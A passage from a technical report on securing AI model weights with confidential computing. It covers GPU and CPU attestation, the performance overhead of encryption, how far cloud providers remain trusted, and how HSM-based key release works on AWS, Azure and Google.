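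Usually, software inside the confidential VM collects and checks the GPU's report, and the processor's report is used to verify that software. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that places the GPU report in the user-data field of the Intel quote. The field is too small for a whole report, so in practice it would have to carry a hash of the report, with the report itself sent alongside. The system repeats the check about every 72 minutes, with a new random number each time.

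NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a similar arrangement, in which an agent inside the VM gathers evidence from both the processor and the GPU for attested key release.

A VM running an attacker's software could include in its own report a GPU report copied from anywhere, so the verifier must also recognise the software that collected the GPU report. That software includes the driver, which the GPU's report does not cover, according to CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). The GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads, but a malicious driver could still tamper with the session set-up. The VM's measurements therefore have to cover the driver, for example through a hash of the disk image that contains it.

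The binding also depends on the processor's signing key. Someone who extracted that key by probing the memory bus could forge the processor's report and attach a genuine GPU report to it.

### The CENSUS evaluation

CENSUS, a security company, tried to make this work on a real cloud. It used early-access A3 machines on Google Cloud, which combined Intel processors running TDX with H100s, and published its results in April 2025. Intel's attestation service offered a combined check of processor and GPU, but it did not work on Google Cloud because of compatibility problems. CENSUS linked the two checks itself:

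1. The client sends a random number to the VM.
2. The VM creates a key pair and a certificate, then requests an Intel quote containing the random number and a hash of the certificate.
3. The client verifies the quote and connects to the server that holds that certificate.
4. Over this connection, the VM checks its GPU and returns a signed result from NVIDIA's attestation service.
5. The client verifies the result and uploads its workload over the same connection.

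Because of the certificate, the client knows that the VM in the Intel quote is the same VM that presents the GPU result.

Attestation generally worked as intended, but CENSUS could independently check only part of the software involved. It rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from source and got the expected hash. Intel offered no way to do the same for the TDX module. Google provided a tool for checking the VM's firmware but did not provide the firmware's source code.

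CENSUS also concluded that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a server's attestation key, and so could produce a false quote with a valid certificate chain. CENSUS considered this unlikely.

CENSUS also ran into practical problems. Installing a newer GPU driver than the deployment guide specified crashed the VM, which could be awkward for a customer who needs a security fix. CENSUS also could not divide an H100 into isolated parts for different customers, and did not establish why.

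The study did not try to break the hardware, and it covered only one early-access set-up, so some of its compatibility findings may be out of date. In 2026, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* described the company's own attestation service as verifying GPU and processor evidence together.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

A large model often needs several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results as they process each request. Within a server, this traffic uses NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. For confidential computing, NVIDIA's GPU generations differ mainly in how they protect this traffic.

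| GPUs and mode | Processor-to-GPU traffic | GPU-to-GPU traffic | GPUs per confidential VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | None | 1 |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Unencrypted | 8 |
| Blackwell | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted | Up to 8 |

Hopper's multi-GPU mode leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. It assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one VM, which keeps other customers off the links, but someone who could tap the links or their switches might read or alter the traffic. Blackwell is therefore a substantial improvement for models spread over several GPUs. NVIDIA is working with Apple and Google to use Blackwell's confidential mode in Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud.

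NVIDIA also designed Blackwell to work without bounce buffers. Under the TDISP standard, the VM authenticates the GPU and then lets it read and write the VM's private memory directly, while hardware encrypts the PCIe link. This removes a copying step and reduces the risk that software leaves something unencrypted, but the VM has to trust the GPU with direct access to its memory.

Direct access needs support from the processor, GPU, firmware and operating system, which has been slow to arrive. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's version 590 driver still offered only bounce buffers on both generations, and that Linux added the first parts of this support in February 2026. In June 2026, Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential AI services, was still waiting for the rest.

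The next generation, Rubin, extends confidential computing to a rack of 72 GPUs. NVIDIA presented it in January 2026 and planned to make it available from the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). For models that fit in such a rack, the protected group would be nine times as large as on Blackwell.

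### What it costs in speed

Two sets of 2026 measurements compare the same hardware with confidential computing on and off. One is from NVIDIA, and the other is from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Both used Intel TDX, and both come from companies with an interest in reporting low overhead. The number of concurrent requests roughly corresponds to the batch size.

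| Source | Hardware | Model | Concurrent requests | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 4–256 | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 16–64 | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1–32 | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 | 2.8–3.6% |

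Most of the single-GPU slowdown comes from sending instructions from the processor to the GPU, and little of it comes from encrypting the data. Each submission of work took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, and a model may need many submissions for each step of its answer.

For example, the throughput of Qwen3.5-9B at a batch size of 8 fell from 1,772 tokens (pieces of text) a second to 1,179. Each step produces eight tokens, one per request, so the time per step rose from 4.51 milliseconds (8 ÷ 1,772 seconds) to 6.79 milliseconds (8 ÷ 1,179 seconds). The extra 2.28 milliseconds is about what 185 submissions would add at 12 microseconds each.

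Software can avoid much of this slowdown by bundling many operations into one submission. In a synthetic test, bundling cut the time per step in confidential mode from 2.41 times normal to 1.04 times normal.

The worst result in the table has another cause. The standard software normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next one, but confidential mode makes the GPU wait for the copy. A patch moves the copying to a separate worker. The table is weaker evidence for this explanation than it appears, because the patched and unpatched rows use different models, and a fixed delay matters less on a slower, larger one. But Asad and Grunseid report that the patch cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which is about the same as without protection.

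With several GPUs, NVLink encryption adds overhead that software cannot remove. It reduced the speed of direct copies between GPUs by 11–18%. The effect on users depends on the workload. On eight GPUs with 32 concurrent requests, throughput fell by 14.4% with 256-token answers but only about 3% with 2,048-token answers, because reading the prompt requires heavy traffic between GPUs and a longer answer spreads that overhead over more tokens.

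Loading the weights is also much slower. Encrypted copies to a GPU ran at between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes a second in different tests, against 51.6 without protection. A 400-gigabyte model divided among eight GPUs would take roughly 5 to 14 seconds to load instead of 1, if all eight loaded at once. The delay matters little for a service that keeps its weights on the GPUs, because it occurs only at start-up.

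### When one model spans several servers

All these measurements come from single servers. If a model needs 16 Blackwell GPUs, its traffic must leave NVLink and cross the data centre's network. Normally a network card can read and write GPU memory directly, but NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this. The data must instead go from the first GPU to its processor, across the network to the second server's processor, and then to the second GPU, passing through bounce buffers at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the delay this adds.

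The GPU's encryption ends at the processor, so the software in the VM has to protect the data on the network. NVIDIA places connections between applications outside its reference design's trust boundary and leaves developers to set up their own secure channels. The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic does not cover links between accelerators.

Before a VM sends anything to another VM, each should check the other's processor and GPU attestation reports and tie the encrypted channel's keys to those reports. Otherwise, a correctly attested server could send a customer's data over an encrypted channel to a machine that an attacker controls.

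The same problem arises when a service processes prompts on one group of servers and generates answers on another, a common way to improve efficiency. The first group must send the second the model's working memory of each prompt, which can be as sensitive as the prompt itself. In the three-region example, this traffic can stay within a region because Virginia, Frankfurt and Singapore each hold a complete copy of the model.

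## What the cloud provider still controls

Software inside a confidential VM handles each end of an encrypted channel between two attested servers, and the company in the example did not write all of that software. On the large public clouds, the provider usually supplies the first program that runs there, the *guest firmware*. Like a laptop's start-up firmware, it finds a disk, loads the operating system from it and hands over control.

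The guest firmware is often the only software the chip hashes at launch, because the operating system is still on the disk. The measurement in the attestation report may therefore identify the provider's firmware but none of the company's code.

Software in the VM can extend the check from there, with each stage hashing the next before running it. In the chain that Asad and colleagues describe, the kernel (the core of the operating system) records one hash for the whole file system, and the system then verifies each block of the disk against it. Each stage depends on the one before, so if the firmware loads a doctored kernel but records the hash of the genuine one, no later stage will reveal the swap.

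### A study of five services

Eisoldt and colleagues examined whether commercial services really exclude the provider. They assumed that the chips work as designed and that the provider controls everything outside the VM, and they left out side channels and denial of service. Their criteria fall into three groups:

- Identity: which hardware key signs the evidence, and can a customer tell its own VM from someone else's?
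- Measurements: what do the hashes cover at launch and afterwards, what collects them, and can a customer reproduce them?
- The trusted computing base: which components can a customer verify or replace, and which companies must it trust?

To reproduce a measurement, a customer needs the source code and a *reproducible build*, a process that always turns the same source into the same binary. The customer can then read the code, compile it and compare the binary's hash with the one in the report. Without the source, a matching hash shows only that the provider loaded the file it meant to load.

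The researchers chose AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud for their market shares of 31%, 20% and 12%. They covered five services, leaving out Azure's Intel machines, which were still in preview, and Google's Confidential Space, a container service that then used an older AMD technology without memory integrity protection.

| Service in 2025 | What the customer could check | What the customer had to take on trust |
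|---|---|---|
| Azure VMs on AMD | AMD's signature on a stored report | Guest firmware, an added software layer and a virtual security chip |
| Azure containers on AMD | A report from the chip, with a hash of the customer's container policy | The operating system and the program that enforces the policy |
| AWS VMs on AMD | A fresh report, and firmware rebuilt from source | The operating system |
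| Google VMs on AMD | A fresh report | Guest firmware and the operating system |
| Google VMs on Intel | A fresh report, with hashes of later start-up stages | Guest firmware, which records those hashes |

Every service still required customers to trust the provider with part of the stack. Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that, strictly speaking, this makes the services superfluous, since the purpose of confidential computing is to remove the need for that trust. The gaps differ considerably in who could exploit them, and providers have since narrowed some.

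### Closed guest firmware

A dishonest provider could build a back door into the guest firmware. This firmware would run inside protected memory before any of the customer's software and could start an altered operating system that later copies out the model's key.

AWS publishes the source code of the firmware for its AMD machines, and the study found that a customer could reproduce the firmware's measurement. Google's firmware was closed source and still is. However, according to Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware*, a customer can now fetch a signed statement of the expected measurements, download the firmware binary and confirm that its hash matches. Google also publishes code showing how it derives the measurements from the binary. Because the source is closed, customers cannot check how the binary was built from it.

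A customer asked about that step in *Open source OVMF binaries*, an undated thread on Google Cloud's forum. Someone replying for Google answered "Not currently", explaining that reproducible builds are hard to sustain because the underlying open-source project and the build tools keep changing. The customer had also tried to recompute an Intel measurement from the binary and got a different value. The person replying for Google asked for details and mentioned that a hypervisor bug had affected that measurement, but that a recent release should have fixed it.

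When the customer asked whether they had to trust Google's binaries, a second reply said that signed firmware lets customers know they are running an approved release rather than one made to target them. The signature alone cannot establish this, since Google could also sign a special build. The firmware's hash is better evidence because the company can compare it across Frankfurt and Singapore, or with other customers, and an Intel quote that contains it is a lasting record of which firmware ran. These comparisons would not reveal a back door in the standard release.

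The GPU check also depends on this firmware. A GPU's report leaves out the driver, so Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* relies on Secure Boot to cover it. Secure Boot makes the firmware and bootloader refuse software without an approved signature, and Google's closed firmware has to enforce that rule. In 2025, Eisoldt and colleagues found that a Google VM's attestation report did not show that Secure Boot had been switched on.

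### An operating system the chip does not measure

On the AMD machines at AWS and Google, the study found that the chip's measurement covered the guest firmware and stopped there. Someone who controls the hypervisor in Frankfurt could use this to obtain the model's key:

1. The attacker starts a new confidential VM with the provider's genuine firmware.
2. The attacker attaches a disk that holds an operating system of their own.
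3. That system generates a key pair and asks the chip for a report containing a hash of the public key.
4. The chip returns a genuine report with exactly the measurement the company expects.
5. The company's key management service encrypts the model's key for the impostor and sends it.

The attacker could also be another customer, because anyone who rents the same type of AMD machine would get the same measurement, and on AWS the same VLEK could sign the report. The key management service therefore needs another way to recognise the company's own VMs, such as the provider's account system, which again gives the provider a role in the decision.

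AMD's design allows two remedies. In the first, the owner supplies a public key at launch, and the chip includes a hash of it in the report. In the second, called *measured direct boot*, the hypervisor writes hashes of the kernel and its start-up settings into a table inside the firmware before the chip measures the firmware. The firmware later checks what it loads against the table, so the launch measurement covers the kernel too. None of the three providers let customers supply the key, and neither AWS nor Google measured the operating system this way.

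Eisoldt and colleagues found that a closed-source AWS tool modifies each machine image before launch, and that customers cannot export the result. A dishonest provider could insert a program at that stage. Even if the chip had measured the altered image, the customer would have had no correct hash to compare the measurement with.

In September 2025, AWS addressed part of this by introducing attestation for its ordinary VMs, including those with GPUs (AWS, 2025). AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that this relies on images that come with a hash of their entire contents, which the customer obtains when creating the image. If somebody later alters the start-up software or the disk, an honest measurement will no longer match the hash.

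However, the measurement comes from AWS. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* states that AWS's hypervisor signs the evidence. The two registers for AWS's early boot code hold constant values so that AWS can update that code without locking customers out. AWS's document therefore covers the operating system but not the firmware, which the AMD report covers. A customer who used both would still have to trust AWS about the operating system, because the AMD report omits it.

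Google's AMD machines still have the gap they had in 2025. According to Google's current documentation, the AMD report covers only the hardware and firmware environment, while software that Google manages is responsible for kernel integrity.

The Intel machines do better because TDX has the extra registers that firmware can fill as the VM starts. If an intruder attaches a different operating system, Google's genuine firmware records a different hash and the company's verifier rejects the VM. To get past that check, the intruder would need to change the firmware. Google now also puts a hash of the customer's project number, zone and VM number into the quote, according to its *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*. That hash distinguishes two customers running identical images, but it does not protect against Google, whose infrastructure supplies it.

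### Azure's paravisor and virtual TPM

On Azure, Microsoft also adds a *paravisor*, provider software that runs inside the confidential VM with more privilege than the customer's operating system. According to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), it supplies virtual drivers between the operating system and the hypervisor and lets the provider move a running VM to another server.

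Memory encryption does not protect the customer from the paravisor, because the paravisor is inside the VM. A malicious paravisor could read the weights. On Azure's AMD machines, it also ran between the operating system and the chip, so the customer's software could not request an attestation report. Instead, the paravisor requested one at start-up and stored it in a virtual TPM.

A *trusted platform module* (TPM) is a security chip that stores cumulative hashes of a computer's start-up software and signs them with its own key. A *virtual TPM* imitates that chip in software, so whoever supplies the software could make it sign false hashes. Azure's virtual TPM runs in the paravisor, and AWS's runs outside the VM. Eisoldt and colleagues found no description of how Google's works and assumed that it also runs outside the VM. According to Google's documentation, it is software that Google manages.

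The chip signs the stored report at start-up, so the report cannot include a random number that a verifier chooses later. The virtual TPM can sign that number instead, and the stored report contains a hash that covers the TPM's public signing key. Proof that the VM is still running therefore depends on the matching private key staying secret. Anyone who copied the private key could use it with the old report on another computer to sign new statements about a VM that no longer exists.

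Eisoldt and colleagues could not find out how Azure generates this key, and they found little documentation of the authority that certifies it. They also warn that virtual TPMs typically keep permanent data in a host file that is often encrypted but has no inherent protection against tampering or replacement with an older copy. Slides from FOSDEM (2026), an open-source conference, still include the question of whether such keys are safe after power-off.

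The paravisor Azure used in 2025 was closed source, so nobody outside Microsoft could reproduce its measurement. Microsoft already had an open-source paravisor, OpenHCL, but Azure's services did not yet use it. Azure's Intel TDX machines, generally available since February 2026, are the first confidential Azure service to use OpenHCL, according to the Microsoft blog post *Announcing general availability of Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs* (simranparkhe, 2026).

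This is an improvement, but the post gives customers no procedure for rebuilding the deployed version and matching its measurement, and it announces no change for the AMD machines. At launch, the new machines were generally available in two regions, both in the western United States, so the company could not have relied on them in Virginia, Frankfurt or Singapore.

In Azure's container service, the customer writes a policy that lists the permitted container contents and commands, and the chip's report includes a hash of that policy. A Microsoft program inside the VM enforces the policy. In 2025, both that program and the operating system beneath it were closed source. Customers had no independent reference value to check them against, so they could not tell whether the program enforced the policy or accepted any container while the report still showed the correct hash.

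### Verification services run by the provider

A customer that does not want to check reports itself can delegate the job. Azure's attestation service retrieves the evidence, applies the customer's policy and returns a signed token. If Microsoft ran the service dishonestly, it could approve a VM that had failed the check.

Microsoft runs the service in an SGX enclave, which lets customers confirm that it is running the code Microsoft specified. Customers cannot read that code, and Eisoldt and colleagues found that the only reference value for checking it came from Microsoft. Microsoft has since added the service to a public ledger of its software signatures. This makes it easier to detect whether the code has been secretly replaced, but outsiders still cannot judge the code itself from the ledger entry.

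Google offers its own verifier for use "if your trust model allows it". Google's documentation limits it to the older AMD SEV machines, although NCC Group (2025) also tested it with Intel TDX in a review of Confidential Space.

Verification of attestation reports is the easiest point of control to remove from the provider. Open-source tools can check reports from AWS and Google machines, and customers can also use another verifier on Azure. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* presents Intel's verification service as an independent option. A customer with an Intel machine already trusts Intel, so using that service adds no new party to trust. An independent verifier still needs reference values, and for closed firmware those come from the provider.

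### AWS Nitro

Amazon also addresses this problem with the *Nitro System*, a set of Amazon-designed cards, a security chip and a small hypervisor used in its modern servers. AWS describes this as "always on" confidential computing that requires no AMD or Intel TEE. Eisoldt and colleagues excluded Nitro's own isolated environments from their comparison because Amazon would be both the cloud provider and the hardware vendor vouching for them.

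AWS's central promise is that nobody, whatever their privileges, has a mechanism for logging in to a Nitro host or reading a VM's memory. Maintenance goes through a limited set of logged commands that cannot reach customer data. As a result, when a subtle fault appears, AWS engineers cannot debug it on the production server and have to reproduce it with the customer on separate hardware.

AWS hired the security firm NCC Group to examine these claims in the last quarter of 2022. Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, describes the work as an architecture review of Nitro's design. Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, quotes the firm's main conclusion that "As a matter of design, NCC Group found no gaps" that would compromise the claims.

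Such a review can find a forgotten login route or a maintenance command that exposes memory, and it is useful to know when it finds neither. But a review of the design cannot establish that every server in Frankfurt follows it, or that it has stayed the same since 2022. The claims also concern what an employee can do. One is that hosts run only tested, signed software from an authorised deployment service, which stops an engineer from installing a private tool. But AWS as a company controls the signing and the service, and could use both to deploy a different hypervisor, by choice or under legal compulsion.

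Security reviews can vary in depth. In its later review of Google's Confidential Space, NCC Group examined the source code of the program that launches workloads and tested the program live. The results apply to version 0.3.2 of that program, and later versions would need another review.

In June 2026, AWS added stronger evidence about its code with a mathematical proof that a small component of the hypervisor keeps each VM's private data from being read or changed without authorisation. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes this component, which controls all access to VMs' memory. According to Wilson's *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (2026), the proof is 330,000 machine-checked lines long. It covers the operations that start, run and stop a VM, and assumes that the compiler and the hardware are correct.

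The proof rules out a large class of mistakes that another tenant or an intruder might exploit. At launch, the component was available only on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs, which would help outsiders judge the component. A customer would still have to find out whether a particular server runs the component, and the Nitro hypervisor signs the evidence about Nitro servers.

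Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) tells developers to treat AWS as "a centralized point of trust". AWS does not really dispute this. Wilson, an AWS vice president, says that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust", and points out that AWS's service terms also include the limits on operator access. Those terms are useful because they give customers a claim if AWS breaks them, but they don't prevent AWS from doing so.

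If the German hospital trusts AWS, it could still use Nitro attestation to check that the company's staff cannot log in and read the hospital's notes. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* describes a VM that gives its owner's administrators no interactive access and can prove this to a third party.

### The providers' case

Eisoldt and colleagues acknowledge that many customers are concerned about parties other than the cloud provider. Banks that pool data to detect money laundering, for example, may worry more about one another than about the provider. They can treat a provider they still trust as a neutral host.

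Providers can also argue that their services stop the more likely attackers, such as a rogue employee or another tenant who escapes from a VM. This is true of a VM that is already running, but less true of attested key release on the AMD machines at AWS and Google, where the impostor described earlier needs only the genuine firmware. Google's Intel machines withstand that attack, so "superfluous" is too harsh for them. An attacker would have to subvert Google's firmware release process, which is far harder than misusing a hypervisor.

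The other argument for having the provider supply guest firmware is maintenance. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* disclosed flaws in Intel's TDX firmware that could let someone controlling the host bypass attestation checks or decrypt a VM's memory. Google had already updated its servers, and most customers didn't need to do anything. Guest firmware also needs patching, and if every customer supplied its own, many would probably leave known flaws unfixed.

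Updates also change measurements. If a company accepts only one firmware hash, new servers in Singapore may be unable to get the model's key until the company approves the newer release. AWS avoids such interruptions by keeping the register values for its boot code constant across updates, but the values would also stay the same if AWS sabotaged the code.

None of this requires the code to be secret. AWS maintains the guest firmware for its AMD machines and publishes the source, so customers can leave the maintenance to AWS and still check the code. According to the second reply on Google's forum, Google had planned for a single build and could do more if enough customers demanded it, which suggests that the obstacle is commercial.

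Some users need to exclude the provider. Gematik, which sets standards for Germany's digital health system, requires technical measures that prevent infrastructure providers from accessing cryptographic material in several of its applications. According to *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), this requires a verifier to be able to rebuild the chain of evidence and check each link independently, from the hardware through the firmware to the workload. A customer that cannot read the firmware will also find it hard to confirm RAND's condition that a TEE run only audited code.

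The pieces a customer needs to verify the whole chain exist separately. In *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an open-source operating-system image for Intel TDX that compiles to the same bytes every time. Their design treats the cloud operator as an adversary. The customer also needs firmware it can inspect, but none of the services in the 2025 study accepted a customer's own. If Google published reproducible firmware for its Intel machines, a customer could check everything that Google supplies inside the VM.

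The table shows the position by component. Rows marked 2025 rest on the findings of Eisoldt and colleagues.

| Component | Supplier | Can the customer rebuild and check it? | Whom the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest firmware, AWS on AMD (2025) | AWS | Yes | AMD, for the measurement |
| Guest firmware, Google | Google | No, but it can download the binary and match its hash | Google |
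| Guest firmware and paravisor, Azure on AMD (2025) | Microsoft | No | Microsoft |
| Paravisor, Azure on Intel | Microsoft | Source is open; Microsoft's launch post gives no way to match it to the running version | Microsoft, until the customer can match it |
| Operating system, AWS on AMD | Customer or AWS, with changes by AWS's tool | Only through AWS's own attestation | AWS |
| Operating system, Google on AMD | Customer or Google | Not through the chip's report | Google |
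| Operating system, Google on Intel | Customer or Google | Yes for a customer's own image, if the firmware records honest hashes | Google |
| Operating system and policy enforcer, Azure containers (2025) | Microsoft | No | Microsoft |
| Virtual TPM | Each provider | No, except where Azure's open paravisor makes a rebuild possible | The provider |
| Verification service | Microsoft, Google or Intel | No, but the customer can run its own verifier | The service's operator, if the customer uses it |
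| Nitro hypervisor | AWS | No; AWS plans third-party review of the isolation component | AWS |

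## Hardware security modules and the release of model keys

These checks determine which servers receive the key to the weights. The key management service keeps its own keys in hardware security modules, so the safety of the weights also depends on those devices and on the people who configure them.

### Inside an HSM

The HSM behind AWS's key management service, KMS, is a computer in a hard metal case with no removable cover, and nobody can load new firmware onto it. According to AWS's *FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2024), only authorised AWS servers and employees can make the HSM use a key, and they must sign their commands.

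The HSMs in a region share a set of *domain keys*, and AWS replaces the active one every day, according to AWS's *Domains and domain state*. Domain keys leave the device because every HSM in the region needs them, but they are encrypted in transit, and only an HSM on the group's membership list can decrypt them.

Customers' keys stay outside the HSMs most of the time. The HSM generates a customer's key, encrypts it under the domain key and sends it to ordinary storage. For each request, the HSM loads the encrypted key, decrypts it and holds it in readable form for a few milliseconds, as AWS explains in its guide to data protection in KMS.

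The HSM keeps unencrypted keys only in memory that needs power, so unplugging it to steal it erases them. It also responds to tampering by shutting down, which erases the keys, if the temperature falls below −8 °C or rises above 54 °C, or if the supply voltage leaves the range of 10 to 14 volts. These limits guard against attackers who chill memory chips to make their contents last longer or disturb the voltage to make a processor skip a check. Against drilling, the policy lists only the strong case and an instruction to look for dents, cracks and drill marks if an HSM unexpectedly reboots or stops responding.

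*Quorum* rules stop a single rogue employee from reconfiguring an HSM. Each AWS operator authenticates their actions with a hardware token. According to AWS's *Internal communication security*, a rule sets how many people in a given role must sign each sensitive command, and the HSM verifies the signatures before acting.

Operators need a quorum to change the rules, the list of operators or the list of HSMs. Controlling the list of HSMs is especially powerful because an HSM encrypts the domain keys to the public key of every listed device. Operators who colluded to add their own computer to the list could probably collect the region's domain keys.

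Campagna, Cohen and colleagues produced a machine-checked proof that the protocol for managing these domains is secure under standard cryptographic assumptions. The proof is good evidence against a design mistake, but it cannot establish that the operators are honest. The assumptions also would not hold against a large enough quantum computer, because the HSMs exchange domain keys using the P-384 curve. AWS offers a hybrid post-quantum key exchange only for connections between customers and KMS.

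### What FIPS 140-3 certification covers

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic devices. An accredited laboratory tests a device's interfaces, case and self-tests, and how it authenticates commands and handles keys. The government then issues a certificate at one of four levels. AWS's HSM meets Level 3.

The Level 3 certificate does not cover non-invasive attacks, in which someone works out a key by measuring a device's power use or electromagnetic radiation. AWS states that this HSM has no defences against them. Level 3 also doesn't require a sealed case to detect drilling and erase the keys, whereas Level 4 does. The certificate therefore offers limited assurance against a skilled attacker who can work on a running HSM.

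The certificate also covers only what is inside the HSM's metal case. The HSM checks that an authorised AWS server sent a command, but AWS's software outside the HSM decides whether the customer allowed the command. For a separate payments service, AWS has outside assessors check operator access and the physical handling of HSMs, according to AWS's *Internal operations*.

Each certificate applies only to particular hardware and firmware versions and can go out of date. Under NIST's schedule, certificates for the older FIPS 140-2 standard moved to a historical list after 21 September 2026. AWS and Microsoft documentation still mentions the older standard, so the company should check which certificate covers the HSMs it uses.

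### From the HSM to the weights

Sending hundreds of gigabytes through an HSM would be impractical, so the company encrypts the weights with a *data key* and has the HSM encrypt only that key. The key that encrypts the data key is the *wrapping key*. On AWS, the hierarchy looks like this:

```
Domain key       shared by one region's HSMs, replaced daily
   | encrypts
Wrapping key     the customer's KMS key, readable only inside an HSM
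   | encrypts
Data key         stored in encrypted form beside the weights
   | encrypts
Model weights    hundreds of gigabytes in ordinary storage
```

(Strictly, the HSM derives a further key from each of the top two and encrypts with that.)

A data key is typically 32 bytes long. To change the wrapping key, the company re-encrypts only those 32 bytes and does not have to re-encrypt a 400-gigabyte file of weights. But a new wrapping key does not protect the weights if someone has copied the data key. The company must then encrypt all the weights again under a new data key, and the thief can still read any copy of the old file.

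AWS's promise that plaintext keys never leave the HSM applies to the wrapping key, not to data keys. By design, the HSM sends each data key over an encrypted session to a KMS server, which can read the key before passing it to the customer. An attacker who controlled that server could collect data keys as they passed through without learning a wrapping key.

The weights themselves never enter the HSM, though RAND has proposed a device that would hold them. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked such a device eighth in importance among measures for AI security and confidential computing fourth.

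### One release in Frankfurt

When a new server in Frankfurt requests the data key, the release should follow these steps. A key service that skipped one would still appear to work, so the company might not notice.

1. The service sends a fresh random number, called a *challenge*. Without it, an attacker who had copied a VM's private key could resend that VM's old report months later and receive the data key.
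2. The VM obtains a report that covers its public key and the challenge. If the report left out the public key, anyone relaying the messages could substitute their own key and open the reply.
3. The verifier follows the report's certificates to a vendor root it already holds. Without this check, anyone could write a report.
4. The verifier compares the measurement, firmware version and debug setting with the policy. Without this, any genuine confidential VM would qualify, including one that the attacker had just rented.
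5. The verifier also confirms that a protected GPU belongs to this VM. Otherwise the weights might end up in an unprotected one.
6. The HSM decrypts the data key, and the service encrypts it to the VM's public key. If the service relied on an ordinary encrypted web connection instead, a proxy at the end of that connection could read the key.
7. The VM decrypts the weights in protected memory and checks the authentication tags on the file. Without those tags, someone with access to the storage could alter the weights unnoticed.
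8. The service logs the release. Without a log, nobody could establish later which servers had received the key.

All of these steps assume that the report is genuine, so an attacker who can forge one defeats them all. Releasing the key is also irreversible. If the company tightens its policy the next day, new servers will have to meet it, but the Frankfurt VM will already have the key.

Microsoft calls its version of this process Secure Key Release. The customer creates an exportable key in an Azure HSM and attaches a release policy. Microsoft's attestation service checks the VM and issues a token. The key service compares the token with the policy and then, according to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar*, encrypts the key to an RSA public key named in the token.

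Azure exports the HSM key itself. If that key is the wrapping key, a VM that receives it can decrypt every data key wrapped with it without another release request, so the company should use a separate wrapping key for each model. Because the exchange uses RSA, the company also cannot protect it with a post-quantum key, though it could in its own release service.

On an AMD confidential VM, Microsoft encrypts the exported key to a temporary key held by the virtual TPM, even if the token lists another key. The virtual TPM is part of Azure's paravisor, so the company has to trust Microsoft's software with the key.

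Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether customers can use a verifier other than Microsoft's. The policy grammar allows tokens from any attestation service that follows the expected format, but *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* states that only tokens from Microsoft's own service are accepted. If the narrower statement is correct, Microsoft takes part in every decision to release a key.

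AWS KMS can also make decryption depend on attestation, but it uses evidence from AWS's Nitro system instead of AMD's report. Google's Confidential Space lets a workload exchange an attestation token for temporary permission to use a key in Google's key service.

### Four arrangements for holding the key

Provider-managed keys are the default on AWS. AWS states that only the account that creates a key controls its access policies, and that no AWS operator has a mechanism for viewing the key. The company has to trust that AWS's software and quorum enforce this.

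**Customer-controlled HSMs in the cloud** give the company devices, or isolated parts of devices, that it does not share with other customers. AWS sells these as CloudHSM, and Microsoft as Cloud HSM and Managed HSM. Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM* describes how Managed HSM separates the customer from the provider. Each customer gets three isolated partitions on HSM adapters made by Marvell. Each partition is connected to an SGX enclave on its server, and the enclave generates random credentials for the partition that no person sees. As owner of the adapter, Microsoft can create, resize and delete partitions but cannot read their contents.

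During set-up, the customer downloads a *security domain*, an encrypted package that the customer can use to rebuild the HSM after a disaster. The customer supplies at least three RSA public keys and chooses how many of the matching private keys are needed to open the package, according to Microsoft's *Security domain in Managed HSM overview*.

The package relies on Shamir's secret sharing. If the quorum is two, the secret is where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each key holder receives a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and reveal the secret, while one point is consistent with every possible secret. Larger quorums use curves that take more points to determine. Microsoft advises using a quorum of three or more if possible and keeping the private keys offline.

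Microsoft says none of its staff can reach a customer's keys, even with physical access to the machines. This protection depends on Intel's SGX and on how Microsoft uses its code-signing key. An enclave shares its secrets only with other enclaves that carry Microsoft's signature for this service, and it protects its stored secrets with a key that depends partly on the same signer. Microsoft needs the signing key to patch the service, but could in principle also use it to sign a version that copies out the HSM credentials. The security domain lets the customer control recovery but gives them no control over Microsoft's code.

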